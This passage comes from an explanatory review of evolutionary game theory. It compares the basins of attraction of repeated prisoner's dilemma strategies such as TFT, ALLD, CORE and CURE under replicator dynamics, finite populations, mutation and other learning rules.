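A player who cheats an LC partner in round m saves the cost c once. The pair then repeats the m − 1 hazing rounds, and in each the cheater misses out on the b − c that continued cooperation would have brought. The numerator of φ is this total loss minus the initial saving. The denominator is the c that an LC player loses to ALLD each time the pair reaches round m. In the notation for pairs, φ equals h_LC/h_ALLD.

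ALLD and LC take the same actions until round m. Any other sequence disagrees with both of them at the same earlier round, so they earn the same against it. Their relative success therefore depends only on their two shares. The ratio of ALLD's share to LC's rises if it is above φ and falls if it is below. If the ratio starts below φ, it stays there, so ALLD can never take over.

The ratio of two shares equals the ratio of two independent exponential draws. The first share exceeds φ times the second with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is therefore an upper bound on the size of ALLD's basin.

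For three-step sequences, the bound is exact if b is at most 2c. In that case, DDC does at least as well against every partner as the six sequences other than ALLD, so the competition is between DDC and ALLD. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, φ is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71, and ALLD's basin covers 1/1.71, or 58%, of all starting mixes. It also covers 58% of the line between ALLD and DDC alone, so including the other six sequences doesn't change ALLD's share.

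Below δ = 0.618, φ is negative for three steps, and ALLD wins from every start that includes it. For other lengths, the bounds at b = 2 and c = 1 are:

| Steps in the sequence | Upper bound on ALLD's basin, δ = 0.9 | Upper bound on ALLD's basin, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% (exact) | 51% (exact) |
| 5 | 32% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 30 | 12% | 4% |
| No limit | 11% | 1% |

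Longer sequences reduce the bound because they allow a longer hazing period. A defector can then exploit LC less often and gives up more rounds of cooperation each time. Russell and colleagues prove that ALLD's basin shrinks to nothing as m grows and δ approaches 1. If m grows while δ stays fixed, the bound levels off at c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)), which is also TFT's threshold share against ALLD.

Accidental restarts weaken the result. If partners who agree still restart with probability r after each round, δ(1 − r) replaces δ in the formula for φ. With r = 10%, the bound stays at 11% or higher, no matter how long the sequences are or how patient the players are. Cooperative sequences can be stable only if r is below (b − c)/b, which is 50% in this example.

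### Why less efficient sequences have larger basins

Even if ALLD does not win, the population may end up with a sequence that wastes many rounds. For b = 2, c = 1 and δ close to 1, a stable cooperative sequence must begin with two defections and end with cooperation, but the steps in between can be anything. Together with ALLD, this makes 17 stable sequences of seven steps. DDCCCCC earns the highest payoff because it cooperates as soon as the minimum hazing period ends.

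Russell and colleagues estimated the basins from 100,000 random starts. For seven steps, a few sequences had large basins and many had small ones, with sizes roughly following a geometric distribution. The sequences with the largest basins had longer hazing periods. In simulations with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.99, the basin of the sequence with the highest payoff shrank as they allowed more steps.

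A pair of four-step sequences shows why. At b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, players earn 0.81 per round in a population of DDCC and 0.73 in a population of DDDC. When the two meet, DDCC cooperates in round three and DDDC defects, so DDDC gains 2, DDCC loses 1, and both restart their sequences. DDCC is stable, but its basin against DDDC is only 17%.

Random starts contain many players like DDDC. Half of all sequences defect at any given step, so a sequence that cooperates early meets many partners who exploit it. Russell and colleagues say this is the main reason efficient sequences do poorly.

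With 128 sequences, a random start gives any particular one an average share of 0.8%, and a share above 5% in only about one draw in 700. Random starts therefore hardly ever have one strategy already established. With only two strategies, the basin size is also the largest invasion that an established population can repel. In a large set, it mostly measures which strategy wins from a mixture of many, so a strategy that could repel a sizable invasion may still have a tiny basin.

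### Counting the same behavior twice

With 100,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.16 percentage points. The choice of strategies to include can change the estimate by far more.

Suppose A needs half of the population to beat B, so its basin is 50%. If we add an exact copy of B under another name, A still needs half of the population but starts with only a third on average. Its starting share exceeds one half in a quarter of the triangle of possible starting populations, so its basin falls to 25%, even though the players' behavior and payoffs have not changed. With three identical copies of B, it is 12.5%. In general, A's basin against k copies of B is (1 − x*)ᵏ, where x* is A's threshold share.

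Strategies with different rules can play identically in a repeated game, so a list of strategies may contain hidden copies. There are 32 deterministic memory-one strategies if we include the first move. In a game without errors, a player who starts with D and defects after both DC and DD will defect forever. Its responses to CC and CD never matter, so four of the 32 strategies behave exactly like ALLD. Similarly, Grim behaves like TFT if the only possible partners are Grim, TFT and ALLD.

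These copies change the error-free contest between TFT and ALLD at b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9 as follows:

| Strategies in the population | Share of starts from which defectors die out |
|---|---|
| TFT and ALLD | 89% |
| TFT and all four versions of ALLD | 62% |
| TFT, Grim and ALLD | 99% |

In all three cases, the population consists of reciprocators and permanent defectors, and defectors die out if reciprocators make up more than 11% of it. The cases differ only in the distribution of random starts.

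Exact copies are easy to deal with by merging them before drawing the starting mixes, but near-copies are harder. Once errors are possible, the four versions of ALLD are different strategies because they react differently after an accidental donation, yet they behave almost identically when errors are rare. There is no obvious degree of similarity at which two strategies should count as one.

### When other strategies change the contest

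Distinct strategies can also change another strategy's basin, even if they would lose on their own. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that a strategy can have a large basin against each rival separately but a small one against all of them together.

A made-up game shows how this can happen. Strategy A always earns 0. Strategies B and C lose 0.1 when they meet A or their own kind, but earn 1 when they meet each other. A takes over from every mixed start against B alone or C alone, so a table of pairwise basins would show A winning 100% of the time against both. But in a population of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, B and C each earn 0.12 and drive A out. When B and C are equally common, A wins only if each of them has less than 9% of the population.

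Even a strategy that is worse than all the others against every partner can affect the outcome. Under the replicator equation such a strategy dies out, but until then its players may give one rival an advantage. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, study a different process, in which players choose the best reply to the current population and occasionally mutate. They prove that a modeler can make any strict Nash equilibrium of any symmetric game the only long-run outcome by adding a single suitable strategy that is worse than every original one.

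These results are a reason for caution about the basins reported by Oishi and colleagues, who included only the evolutionarily stable strategies because following all 4,096 reactive strategies at once was not feasible. Their figures are correct for that small set, but strategies that are not stable themselves can still determine which stable one wins. In the donation game, for example, the presence of ALLC stops TFT from taking over when errors occur.

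### Choosing strategies without bias

García and Traulsen argue that modelers too often pick strategies by hand and so influence the result. They propose three principles. A model should include all strategies of the same complexity, so that it does not favor one kind of behavior. It should specify how the interaction works, including what players can observe and do. It should also be connected to established facts about behavior.

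García and Traulsen's first example is the familiar set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Two of these strategies cooperate with each other and only one defects, so the set favors cooperation before selection begins. It also leaves out five of the eight deterministic reactive strategies. In their simulations of small populations with b = 3 and c = 1, the three-strategy set modestly overestimated cooperation. Few modelers would choose to include a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, but in the full set it could become about as common as ALLD.

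The second example is a group project in which players can withdraw and can pay to punish others. A well-known model has four strategies, and in it only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished. If any player can punish or be punished for any behavior, there are 24 strategies, and cooperation collapses. If players who withdraw can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection they produce as much cooperation as the original four.

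A shorter list of strategies is therefore sometimes better. If the project is a group hunt, people who stay at home may be unable to tell who contributed, which is a reason to exclude strategies in which they punish others. García and Traulsen want modelers to justify such restrictions by the situation, not by the result they hope to explain.

Their third example concerns reputation. In the standard model, everyone judges behavior by the same social norm, and players differ only in how they respond to good and bad reputations. This gives four strategies and, under a suitable norm, a high level of cooperation. But experiments show that people use different norms. If each strategy also includes one of 16 norms, there are 64 strategies, and cooperation collapses because norms that earn the same payoffs replace each other by chance.

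García and Traulsen defend larger sets against the objection that they include behavior hardly anyone shows, such as defectors who punish cooperators, because a rare strategy can still open a path into or out of cooperation. A model that explains why a behavior is rare is also more convincing than one that leaves it out. Complete sets become too large when memories are long, so they suggest exploring the strategies by computer first and then analyzing the important ones mathematically. They see reinforcement learning, in which artificial agents learn by trial and error, as another way to search large sets without choosing strategies by hand.

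Including every strategy of a given complexity prevents the modeler from picking favorites, but it does not determine how common each behavior should be at the start. In the complete set of 32 memory-one strategies, drawing the starting shares uniformly at random gives permanent defection an average share of one eighth in an error-free game, because four strategies produce it. TFT gets one thirty-second. If the set contains only the eight strategies that respond to the partner's last action, permanent defection and TFT each get one eighth. Both sets include every strategy of their given complexity, so a basin estimated from either one still depends on how much memory the modeler allowed.

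## Do basin sizes agree with finite populations, mutation and other learning rules?

Even for a fixed set of strategies, basin sizes depend on the replicator equation's assumptions that the population is infinite, no new strategies appear, and each strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Chance can raise a rare strategy above its threshold share in a finite population, and mutation can do so in a population of any size. Other learning rules can change the basins themselves.

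### Fixation in a finite population

The Moran process is a common model of a finite population. At each step, one of N players reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection, between 0 and 1. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect on who reproduces.

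Other models describe learning instead of reproduction. In the imitation process used by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, a randomly chosen learner compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff))).

Here β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the learner copies the role model with probability 1/2. At large β the learner almost always copies a role model who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less.

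Without mutation, both processes end with everyone using the same strategy. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over. To calculate it, let rᵢ be the chance that the number of A players falls from i to i − 1 in the next step, divided by the chance that it rises to i + 1. This ratio is B's fitness divided by A's in the Moran process, and e^(−β × A's payoff lead) in the imitation process.

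Let φᵢ be A's chance of taking over from i players. This chance must equal its average value after the next change, so

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = rᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

The first increase, from φ₀ = 0 to φ₁, is ρ. The next is ρr₁, the one after that ρr₁r₂, and so on. All N increases add up to φ_N = 1, which gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_(N−1)).

If payoffs have no effect, every rᵢ is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection is said to favor a mutant's takeover if ρ is greater than this neutral value.

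### The one-third law

Suppose selection is weak, so that rᵢ is approximately 1 − sLᵢ, where Lᵢ is A's lead in average payoff when there are i A players and s is a small number. The denominator of the formula then becomes

N − s[(N − 1)L₁ + (N − 2)L₂ + … + L_(N−1)].

Selection favors A's takeover if the sum in brackets is positive. Small values of i have the largest weights because a lone mutant's descendants usually remain few. With these weights, the average value of i is (N + 1)/3, or about a third of a large population. A's lead changes linearly with its population share, so the weighted average of the lead is its value when that share is about one third.

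This is the one-third law of Nowak and colleagues. In a large population with weak selection, a lone A player has a better than neutral chance of taking over a B population if A earns more than B at a share of one third. For a bistable pair, this means that A's threshold share must be below one third and its basin larger than two thirds. In terms of payoffs, the condition is

π_AA + 2π_AB > π_BA + 2π_BB.

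The condition for risk dominance is the same but without the factors of two. The one-third law gives more weight to encounters with B because a rare mutant mostly meets B players.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, applies three standards to TFT against ALLD. With the error-free payoffs, each sets a lower bound on the continuation probability:

| Standard for TFT | Threshold share | Bound on δ | Bound at b = 2, c = 1 | Expected rounds |
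|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | below 1 | c/b | 0.50 | 2 |
| Larger basin | below 1/2 | 2c/(b + c) | 0.67 | 3 |
| Lone mutant favored (weak selection, large N) | below 1/3 | 3c/(b + 2c) | 0.75 | 4 |

At δ = 0.7, for example, TFT has a basin of 57%, but a lone TFT player has a worse chance of taking over than a neutral mutant.

Games must last longer for selection to favor TFT in smaller populations. In a population of two, selection always opposes TFT because a TFT player who meets a defector helps its only competitor. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Nowak and colleagues find that weak selection can favor TFT if games last on average more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four and 3 in a very large one.

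They also adapt evolutionary stability to finite populations. A strategy is stable if a lone mutant earns less than the residents and has a fixation probability below 1/N. Whether a strategy is stable can therefore depend on population size. In one of their examples, B dominates A in an infinite population, but A is the only stable strategy in populations of up to 17. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight possible selection scenarios for two strategies in finite populations, compared with three in infinite ones.

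### A large basin and a tiny chance of takeover

With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT has a basin of 89% against ALLD. If i players in a population of N use TFT, its lead per round is (0.9i − 1 − 0.1N)/(N − 1). Putting this into the fixation formula for the imitation process gives the following chances for a lone TFT player:

| Strength of selection β | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 1% | 0.1% |
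| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.02% | about 10⁻²⁶ |

Weak selection helps TFT because it adds little to the risk of early extinction and makes a takeover more likely once TFT has spread. Under strong selection, TFT almost never spreads that widely. In a population of 100, TFT earns more than ALLD only when at least 13 players use it, and in a population of 1,000, only when at least 113 do. Nowak and colleagues show that if the resident strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium, a lone mutant's chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows, at any fixed strength of selection.

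The 50% criterion instead concerns the ratio of two fixation probabilities. In the population of 100, a lone TFT player is e^(34β) times as likely to take over from ALLD as a lone ALLD player is to take over from TFT. At β = 10 this ratio exceeds 10¹⁴⁷, even though a lone TFT player takes over only about once in 4,300 attempts. The larger basin therefore correctly indicates which takeover is more probable, but not whether it is likely to happen.

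When mutation is rare, this ratio determines which strategy is more common in the long run. García and Traulsen (2012) confirm in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the risk-dominant strategy is more common in a large population with equal mutation rates, as in the earlier model of rare shocks. At β = 0.1 in the population of 100, ALLD is more common if TFT players mutate into ALLD more than 30 times as often as ALLD players mutate into TFT.

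Fixation probabilities also measure the ability to invade separately from the ability to resist invasion. Basin sizes cannot do this for a bistable pair, because a single threshold determines both basins. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, calculated fixation probabilities for all pairs of 164 strategies, including some they had trained for the Moran process. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximize their total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves, to recognize their own kind.

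With more than two strategies, a strategy that invades successfully may soon be replaced. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* examines a population of 100 with implementation errors and four strategies: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a reversed TFT that does the opposite of its partner's last action. A lone TFT player takes over a population of ALLD players with a probability of 1.3%, slightly above the 1% for a neutral mutant. But under rare mutation, the population spends 61.9% of its time at ALLD. TFT needs at least two players to have an advantage among defectors, whereas a lone ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and a lone ALLD player has one among ALLC players.

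TFT does better in the error-free games of García and Traulsen, who include all eight deterministic reactive strategies. When every strategy can mutate into every other with equal probability, TFT is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtakes it only when selection is very strong. García and Traulsen also study a version in which a mutation can change only one part of a strategy: its first move, its response to cooperation or its response to defection. ALLD then overtakes TFT at much weaker selection, even though the payoffs and pairwise basins are the same. TFT and ALLD differ in two of the three parts, so ALLD can no longer mutate into TFT in a single step.

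### Mutation can remove a basin

If mutation is frequent enough, a population of defectors always contains some TFT players. Suppose that TFT and ALLD players switch to the other strategy at a small rate μ per unit of time. TFT's share x then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[h_TFT·x − h_ALLD(1 − x)] + μ(1 − 2x).

For b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT's threshold without mutation is 11.1%. At μ = 0.001, a population of defectors settles at about 1% TFT, and the threshold falls to 10.1%. As μ increases, these two points move closer together until they meet and disappear at about μ = 0.003. Above this rate, almost all players end up using TFT, whatever the starting population. At δ = 0.75, ALLD's basin is 33% instead of 11%, and removing it takes a higher but still fairly low mutation rate of about 0.027.

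Mutation can also sustain cooperation when ALLC is present. Without mutation, ALLD took over in Toupo and colleagues' model once TFT players paid even a small cost for keeping track of their partners. With mutation, the model can reach a limit cycle, in which the population repeatedly moves from mostly ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back. Unlike the closed loops in the error-prone donation game, this cycle attracts nearby populations. At other mutation rates and costs, the population spirals into a stable mixture of all three strategies, as it does in the error-prone donation game with rare mutation.

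Toupo and colleagues tested all six cases in which only one strategy mutates, and only into one other. In each case, a limit cycle can arise at arbitrarily small mutation rates, provided the cost of TFT is also small enough. In one such cycle, where 8% of ALLD's offspring become ALLC players and TFT has a cost of 0.04, defectors are almost absent except during brief spikes.

For some mutation rates and costs, the limit cycle and a state close to ALLD each have a basin. If each strategy can mutate into both others, then at other values the state close to ALLD disappears and the cycle attracts all populations. The basins calculated without mutation do not show this outcome, because ALLD's basin then covers essentially the whole triangle at any positive cost.

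Chance can keep a finite population cycling between cooperation and defection even where an infinite population would spiral into a stable mixture of strategies. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT in ten-round games with mutation. Random changes repeatedly push the finite population away from the stable mixture. It then spirals back towards the mixture, which produces irregular cycles.

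### How much mutation helps?

Many models of direct reciprocity assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Tkadlec and colleagues note that people in experiments try out new strategies far more often than these models assume. They simulated populations, mostly of 100 or 200 players, who could use any reactive strategy, including probabilistic ones. When mutations were rare, players cooperated little if the cost was more than half of the benefit. At a mutation rate of 1%, players cooperated at high levels even when the cost was higher than that.

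Cooperation is highest at intermediate mutation rates. At a mutation rate of 100%, everyone chooses strategies at random and players cooperate about half of the time. As the rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, then rises suddenly to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 10%, and falls again at around 0.01%.

To explain this pattern, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the set to ALLC, ALLD and a version of generous TFT that cooperates after 10% of defections, with b = 1 and c = 0.7. When mutation is very frequent, all three strategies are about equally common. ALLD then earns about 0.37 per round, generous TFT 0.18 and ALLC −0.03, so a little selection mainly helps ALLD.

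With less mutation, selection can remove most of the defectors, but new ones keep appearing. These defectors give generous TFT an advantage over ALLC and stop ALLC from spreading by chance. Mutation also adds generous TFT players to populations of defectors until there are enough of them to succeed. At mutation rates of roughly 2.5% to 6%, players cooperated about 90% of the time.

When mutations are very rare, ALLC can replace generous TFT by chance, and ALLD can then replace ALLC. At mutation rates of 0.4% or less, nearly everyone used ALLD nearly all the time. In this game, generous TFT spreads against ALLD once its share exceeds 26%, so its basin is 74%. That satisfies both the 50% criterion and the one-third law, but neither accounts for the path through ALLC.

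Nowak's 2026 paper on simple evolutionary processes extends these simulations to much larger populations. Each player's payoff comes from only a few randomly matched games, and the player then compares it with a role model's. With 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 1% and memory-one strategies that can include intermediate probabilities, populations reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas tested. Populations of 100 often failed to reach it, especially in donation games.

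This is consistent with the fixation probabilities above, which fall steeply as the population grows, because those describe a lone mutant. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, about ten new strategies appear in every generation, so reciprocators can accumulate instead of each having to succeed alone.

Nowak also measured how long populations stayed cooperative when the cost was nearly as large as the benefit. More mutation shortened these periods in populations of 100, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 it left them about as long or lengthened them, up to the point where mutation overwhelmed selection. Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators gradually became too lenient, and a diverse community slowed this drift. When the simulations allowed only the 16 memory-one strategies at the corners of the cube, populations no longer reached the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemmas.

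### Copying others or choosing the best reply

Bladon and colleagues show that, without mutation, a very large population follows the same paths under the Moran process as under the replicator equation, but at a different speed. The paths can differ when players choose strategies by reasoning about the whole population.

In best-response dynamics, a small fraction of players at every moment switch to whichever strategy currently earns the most. With only two strategies, the one that earns more grows, as it does under replicator dynamics, so the basins are the same. At b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT's basin against ALLD is still 89%.

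With ALLC added, and still no errors, the two rules give very different results. Under the replicator equation, ALLD takes over if TFT starts below 11%, which covers 21% of the triangle. Under best-response dynamics, the strategy that earns the most at the start takes over. That strategy is ALLD unless TFT's share exceeds ALLC's by at least 11 percentage points. As players switch to ALLD, the shares of TFT and ALLC shrink by the same factor, so ALLD continues to earn the most. In all other starting mixes, TFT earns the most and continues to do so.

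| Strategies and learning rule | Starts from which ALLD takes over |
|---|---|
| TFT and ALLD, either rule | 11% |
| ALLC, TFT and ALLD, replicator equation | 21% |
| ALLC, TFT and ALLD, best-response dynamics | 60% |

The rules disagree for some starting mixes, including an equal mix of all three strategies. Under the replicator equation, ALLD grows fastest at first, but TFT also earns more than the average and grows, while ALLC declines. Once the defectors mostly face TFT, they lose their advantage and die out. Under best-response dynamics, players give up TFT as quickly as ALLC, even though TFT earns much more, because neither is the best strategy at that moment.

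Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, prove that two rules can disagree about nearly every start. Their example is a family of games with three strategies, and one member has these payoffs:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the strategies start with equal shares, B loses heavily against A and has by far the lowest payoff, so it quickly disappears under the replicator equation. A's payoff is also negative at first, but it is well above the average, so A grows and eventually replaces C.

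Under best-response dynamics, players first switch to C, which never loses anything. As they do, A and B shrink by the same factor, so A still loses more from meeting B than it gains from meeting A. When A's share falls below 0.2%, B becomes the best reply and takes over. As the payoff of 10 grows and the other payoffs are adjusted to match, the share of starting points from which both rules lead to the same outcome approaches zero.

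Golman and Page admit that such a game is unlikely to arise in the real world, and offer a second example closer to problems of cooperation. Players can work alone for a safe payoff, cooperate for a potentially much larger one, try to cooperate but fail, or exploit those who fail. Best-response dynamics almost always lead to everyone working alone, because players first rush to exploit the failed cooperators, and successful cooperation becomes too rare to be worthwhile. The replicator equation almost always leads to cooperation, because the exploiters' gains cancel their victims' losses in the population average. The successful cooperators' payoff therefore stays above average, and their share of the population grows.

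People may also use several learning rules at once. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* combines the replicator equation with a rule by which players imitate the best strategy. In one class of coordination games, adding even a small amount of a second rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Learning from the last payoff

Even with two strategies, the rules agree only if players compare average payoffs. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) question this assumption in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. Models often assume that players remember only one round when they choose an action, but know their average payoff over many rounds and partners when they choose a strategy. In the alternative model, a learner and a role model compare only what each earned in the last round of their most recent game.

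If selection is very strong, only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the differences. A TFT player whose last partner also used TFT earned b − c, which is more than a defector earned unless that defector's last round happened to be the first with a TFT player. For TFT and ALLD at δ = 0.9, working through all such comparisons in a large population gives the following threshold shares for TFT:

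| Benefit b (c = 1) | Learners compare average payoffs | Learners compare last payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 56% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

When learners compare last payoffs, TFT's basin is 90% regardless of the benefit, b. At b = 1.2, this rule gives TFT the relative advantage, which ALLD has when learners compare average payoffs. At b = 10, TFT's basin is smaller than when learners compare averages.

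Glynatsi and colleagues derive a similar result for cooperators who sometimes forgive. Let q be the probability of cooperating after a defection. If learners compare average payoffs, a cooperative population can resist a lone defector as long as q is below 1 − c/(δb). If they compare payoffs from the last round, q must be below 1 − 1/(2δ), so it can never exceed one half, whatever the values of b and c.

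They then simulated populations of 100 players with the full range of reactive strategies, rare mutation and games of 1,000 rounds on average. When learners compared average payoffs, players cooperated 52% of the time at b = 3 and 98% at b = 10 (with c = 1). When learners compared only their last payoffs, these rates fell to 37% and 51%. Defectors also became harder to replace. At b = 10, it took an average of 798 mutants before one took over an ALLD population, compared with 159 when learners compared averages. Comparing the last two or three payoffs was enough to bring cooperation rates close to those for full averages.

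## What do comparisons of newer strategies such as CORE and CURE find?

Several recent studies use pairwise basins to test new strategies. In the fullest example, a 2025 paper on coordinated reciprocity, Zhang and colleagues introduce CORE, which builds on an older family of strategies that starts with WSLS. They use the 50% criterion to compare CORE with each of six rivals, then add third strategies. Finally, they test CORE in finite populations against tens of thousands of other strategies.

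### From WSLS to All-or-None

According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies cooperate fully with their own kind when errors are rare: ALLC, WSLS and a strategy that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only WSLS can be a Nash equilibrium, and only if b is at least 2c. Since WSLS punishes for only one round, ALLD earns b/2 on average against it, which is more than the b − c from mutual cooperation when b is below 2c.

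In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) looked for similar strategies with longer punishments. They required a strategy to keep up mutual cooperation, to restore it within about k rounds of an error, and to defect for at least k rounds after being exploited. They proved that every strategy with these properties is equivalent to All-or-None (AoNₖ), which cooperates only if the two players' actions matched in each of the last k rounds. WSLS is AoN₁. AoNₖ is an equilibrium if b/c is at least (k + 1)/k, which is 2 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.2 for k = 5.

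Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies at an error rate of 1%. Only 11 were both stable and fully cooperative. Four were equivalent to AoN₂ and four to AoN₁. The other three were versions of AoN₁ that punish one round late.

All-or-None players with different values of k fail to cooperate. When AoN₂ meets AoN₅, both defect for two rounds, and then AoN₂ cooperates while AoN₅ still defects. Because their actions differ, both restart their count of matching rounds, and AoN₅ never reaches the five it needs to cooperate.

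### How CORE works

CORE replaces the memory of recent rounds with a counter, θ, which starts at zero and can rise to a fixed threshold θ*. CORE cooperates when the counter is at θ* and defects otherwise. After each round, the counter changes as follows:

- If both players chose the same action, it rises by one, or stays at θ* if it is already there.
- If they chose different actions and the counter was below θ*, it falls by one, or stays at zero.
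- If they chose different actions and the counter was at θ*, it resets to zero.

With θ* = 1, the counter is at 1 after a round of matching actions and at 0 otherwise, so CORE is then WSLS.

Two CORE players with the same threshold defect together θ* times and then cooperate until an error restarts the sequence. CORE players with different thresholds can usually cooperate too, because a mismatch below the threshold subtracts only one point. With thresholds of 2 and 5, the more demanding player gains two points and loses one in every three rounds, and both cooperate from round 12 on.

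Zhang and colleagues stress that CORE pairs cooperate more than AoN pairs when θ* equals k, but the difference is tiny at their error rate of 0.1%. With a threshold of 10, both kinds of pair cooperate in 97.9% of rounds. With a threshold of 50, CORE pairs cooperate in 90.8% of rounds and AoN pairs in 90.4%. CORE's greater strength is that it can cooperate across different thresholds.

### The test against ALLD, worked by hand

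When errors are vanishingly rare, CORE plays a simple cycle against ALLD. Both defect θ* times, which brings the counter to its threshold. CORE then cooperates once, the defector takes b, and the counter resets. The cycle lasts θ* + 1 rounds, so ALLD earns b/(θ* + 1) per round and CORE loses c/(θ* + 1). Two CORE players earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing, so

h_CORE = (b − c) − b/(θ* + 1),

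h_ALLD = c/(θ* + 1).

Dividing h_ALLD by the sum of the two gives CORE's threshold share:

x* = c / ((b − c)θ*).

AoNₖ plays the same cycle against ALLD, so the formula also holds for AoN with k in place of θ*. For c = 1, CORE's basin is:

| CORE's threshold θ* | b = 1.2 | b = 1.5 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | none | none | none | 50% |
| 2 | none | none | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | none | 33% | 67% | 83% |
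| 4 | none | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | none | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues used b = 1.5 and found, in agreement with the table, that ALLD has the larger basin at θ* = 3 and that CORE gains the advantage as θ* rises. At θ* = 4, the two basins are equal in the limit of rare errors, but at the 0.1% error rate Zhang and colleagues used, CORE's basin is 49.6%, slightly smaller than ALLD's.

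They also prove that CORE is a Nash equilibrium if θ* is at least c/(b − c), which is 2 for b = 1.5. For CORE's basin against ALLD to exceed 50%, θ* must be more than twice that value. Similarly, WSLS is stable against ALLD once b exceeds 2c, but it has the larger basin only when b exceeds 3c.

These results assume infinitely many rounds, so the θ* rounds of defection at the start don't affect average payoffs, but they do in shorter games. Without errors, CORE plays against ALLD and against itself exactly like the last-step cooperator of Russell and colleagues with a hazing period of θ* rounds. In their formula, the sum δ + δ² + … + δ^θ* replaces θ*. For games of ten rounds on average, CORE's basin at b = 1.5 and θ* = 5 falls from 60% to 46%, so ALLD again has the larger basin. Two CORE players also earn only 59% of what they would earn by cooperating from the start.

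### The other five rivals

The remaining rivals include zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which are memory-one strategies that force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortionate ZD strategy in the donation game always earns a fixed multiple of its partner's payoff, for example twice as much. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that such strategies are powerful in single encounters but do not dominate evolving populations.

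*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces CURE, short for cumulative reciprocity. A CURE player cooperates as long as its partner has defected at most Δ more times than it has, where Δ is its tolerance. Li and colleagues prove that in an infinitely repeated game, CURE always gets the same average payoff as its partner. TFT has this property too.

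The table lists the results of Zhang and colleagues for b = 1.5. Its last column gives CORE's basin for θ* = 5, found by tracing how each pair plays when errors are rare:

| Rival | Strategy with the larger basin | CORE's basin at θ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | ALLD at θ* = 3, CORE at higher thresholds | 60% |
| TFT | CORE | about 73% |
| WSLS | CORE | 100% |
| Extortionate ZD | CORE | 100% |
| AoN₅ | AoN₅ if θ* is below 5, CORE if it is above 5 | nearly neutral |
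| CURE | CURE, slightly | 49.7% |

TFT and CURE both force equal payoffs, so if A or B is one of them, A and B earn the same amount, y, when they meet. Then h_A and h_B are each strategy's payoff against itself minus y, and the strategy that earns more against itself has the larger basin. Two TFT players feud and earn 0.25 each, while two CORE players earn about 0.49 each, so CORE has a larger basin than TFT when the two compete.

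CURE recovers from errors even faster than CORE. With Δ = 3, two CURE players earn 0.499 each, slightly more than two CORE players. When CURE and CORE meet, they hardly ever cooperate. CORE's opening defections use up CURE's tolerance. Both then defect until CORE's counter is full, after which each cooperates once while the other defects. This cycle repeats, and they earn only 0.07 each. Neither can invade the other, and CURE's basin is 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the two as nearly equal.

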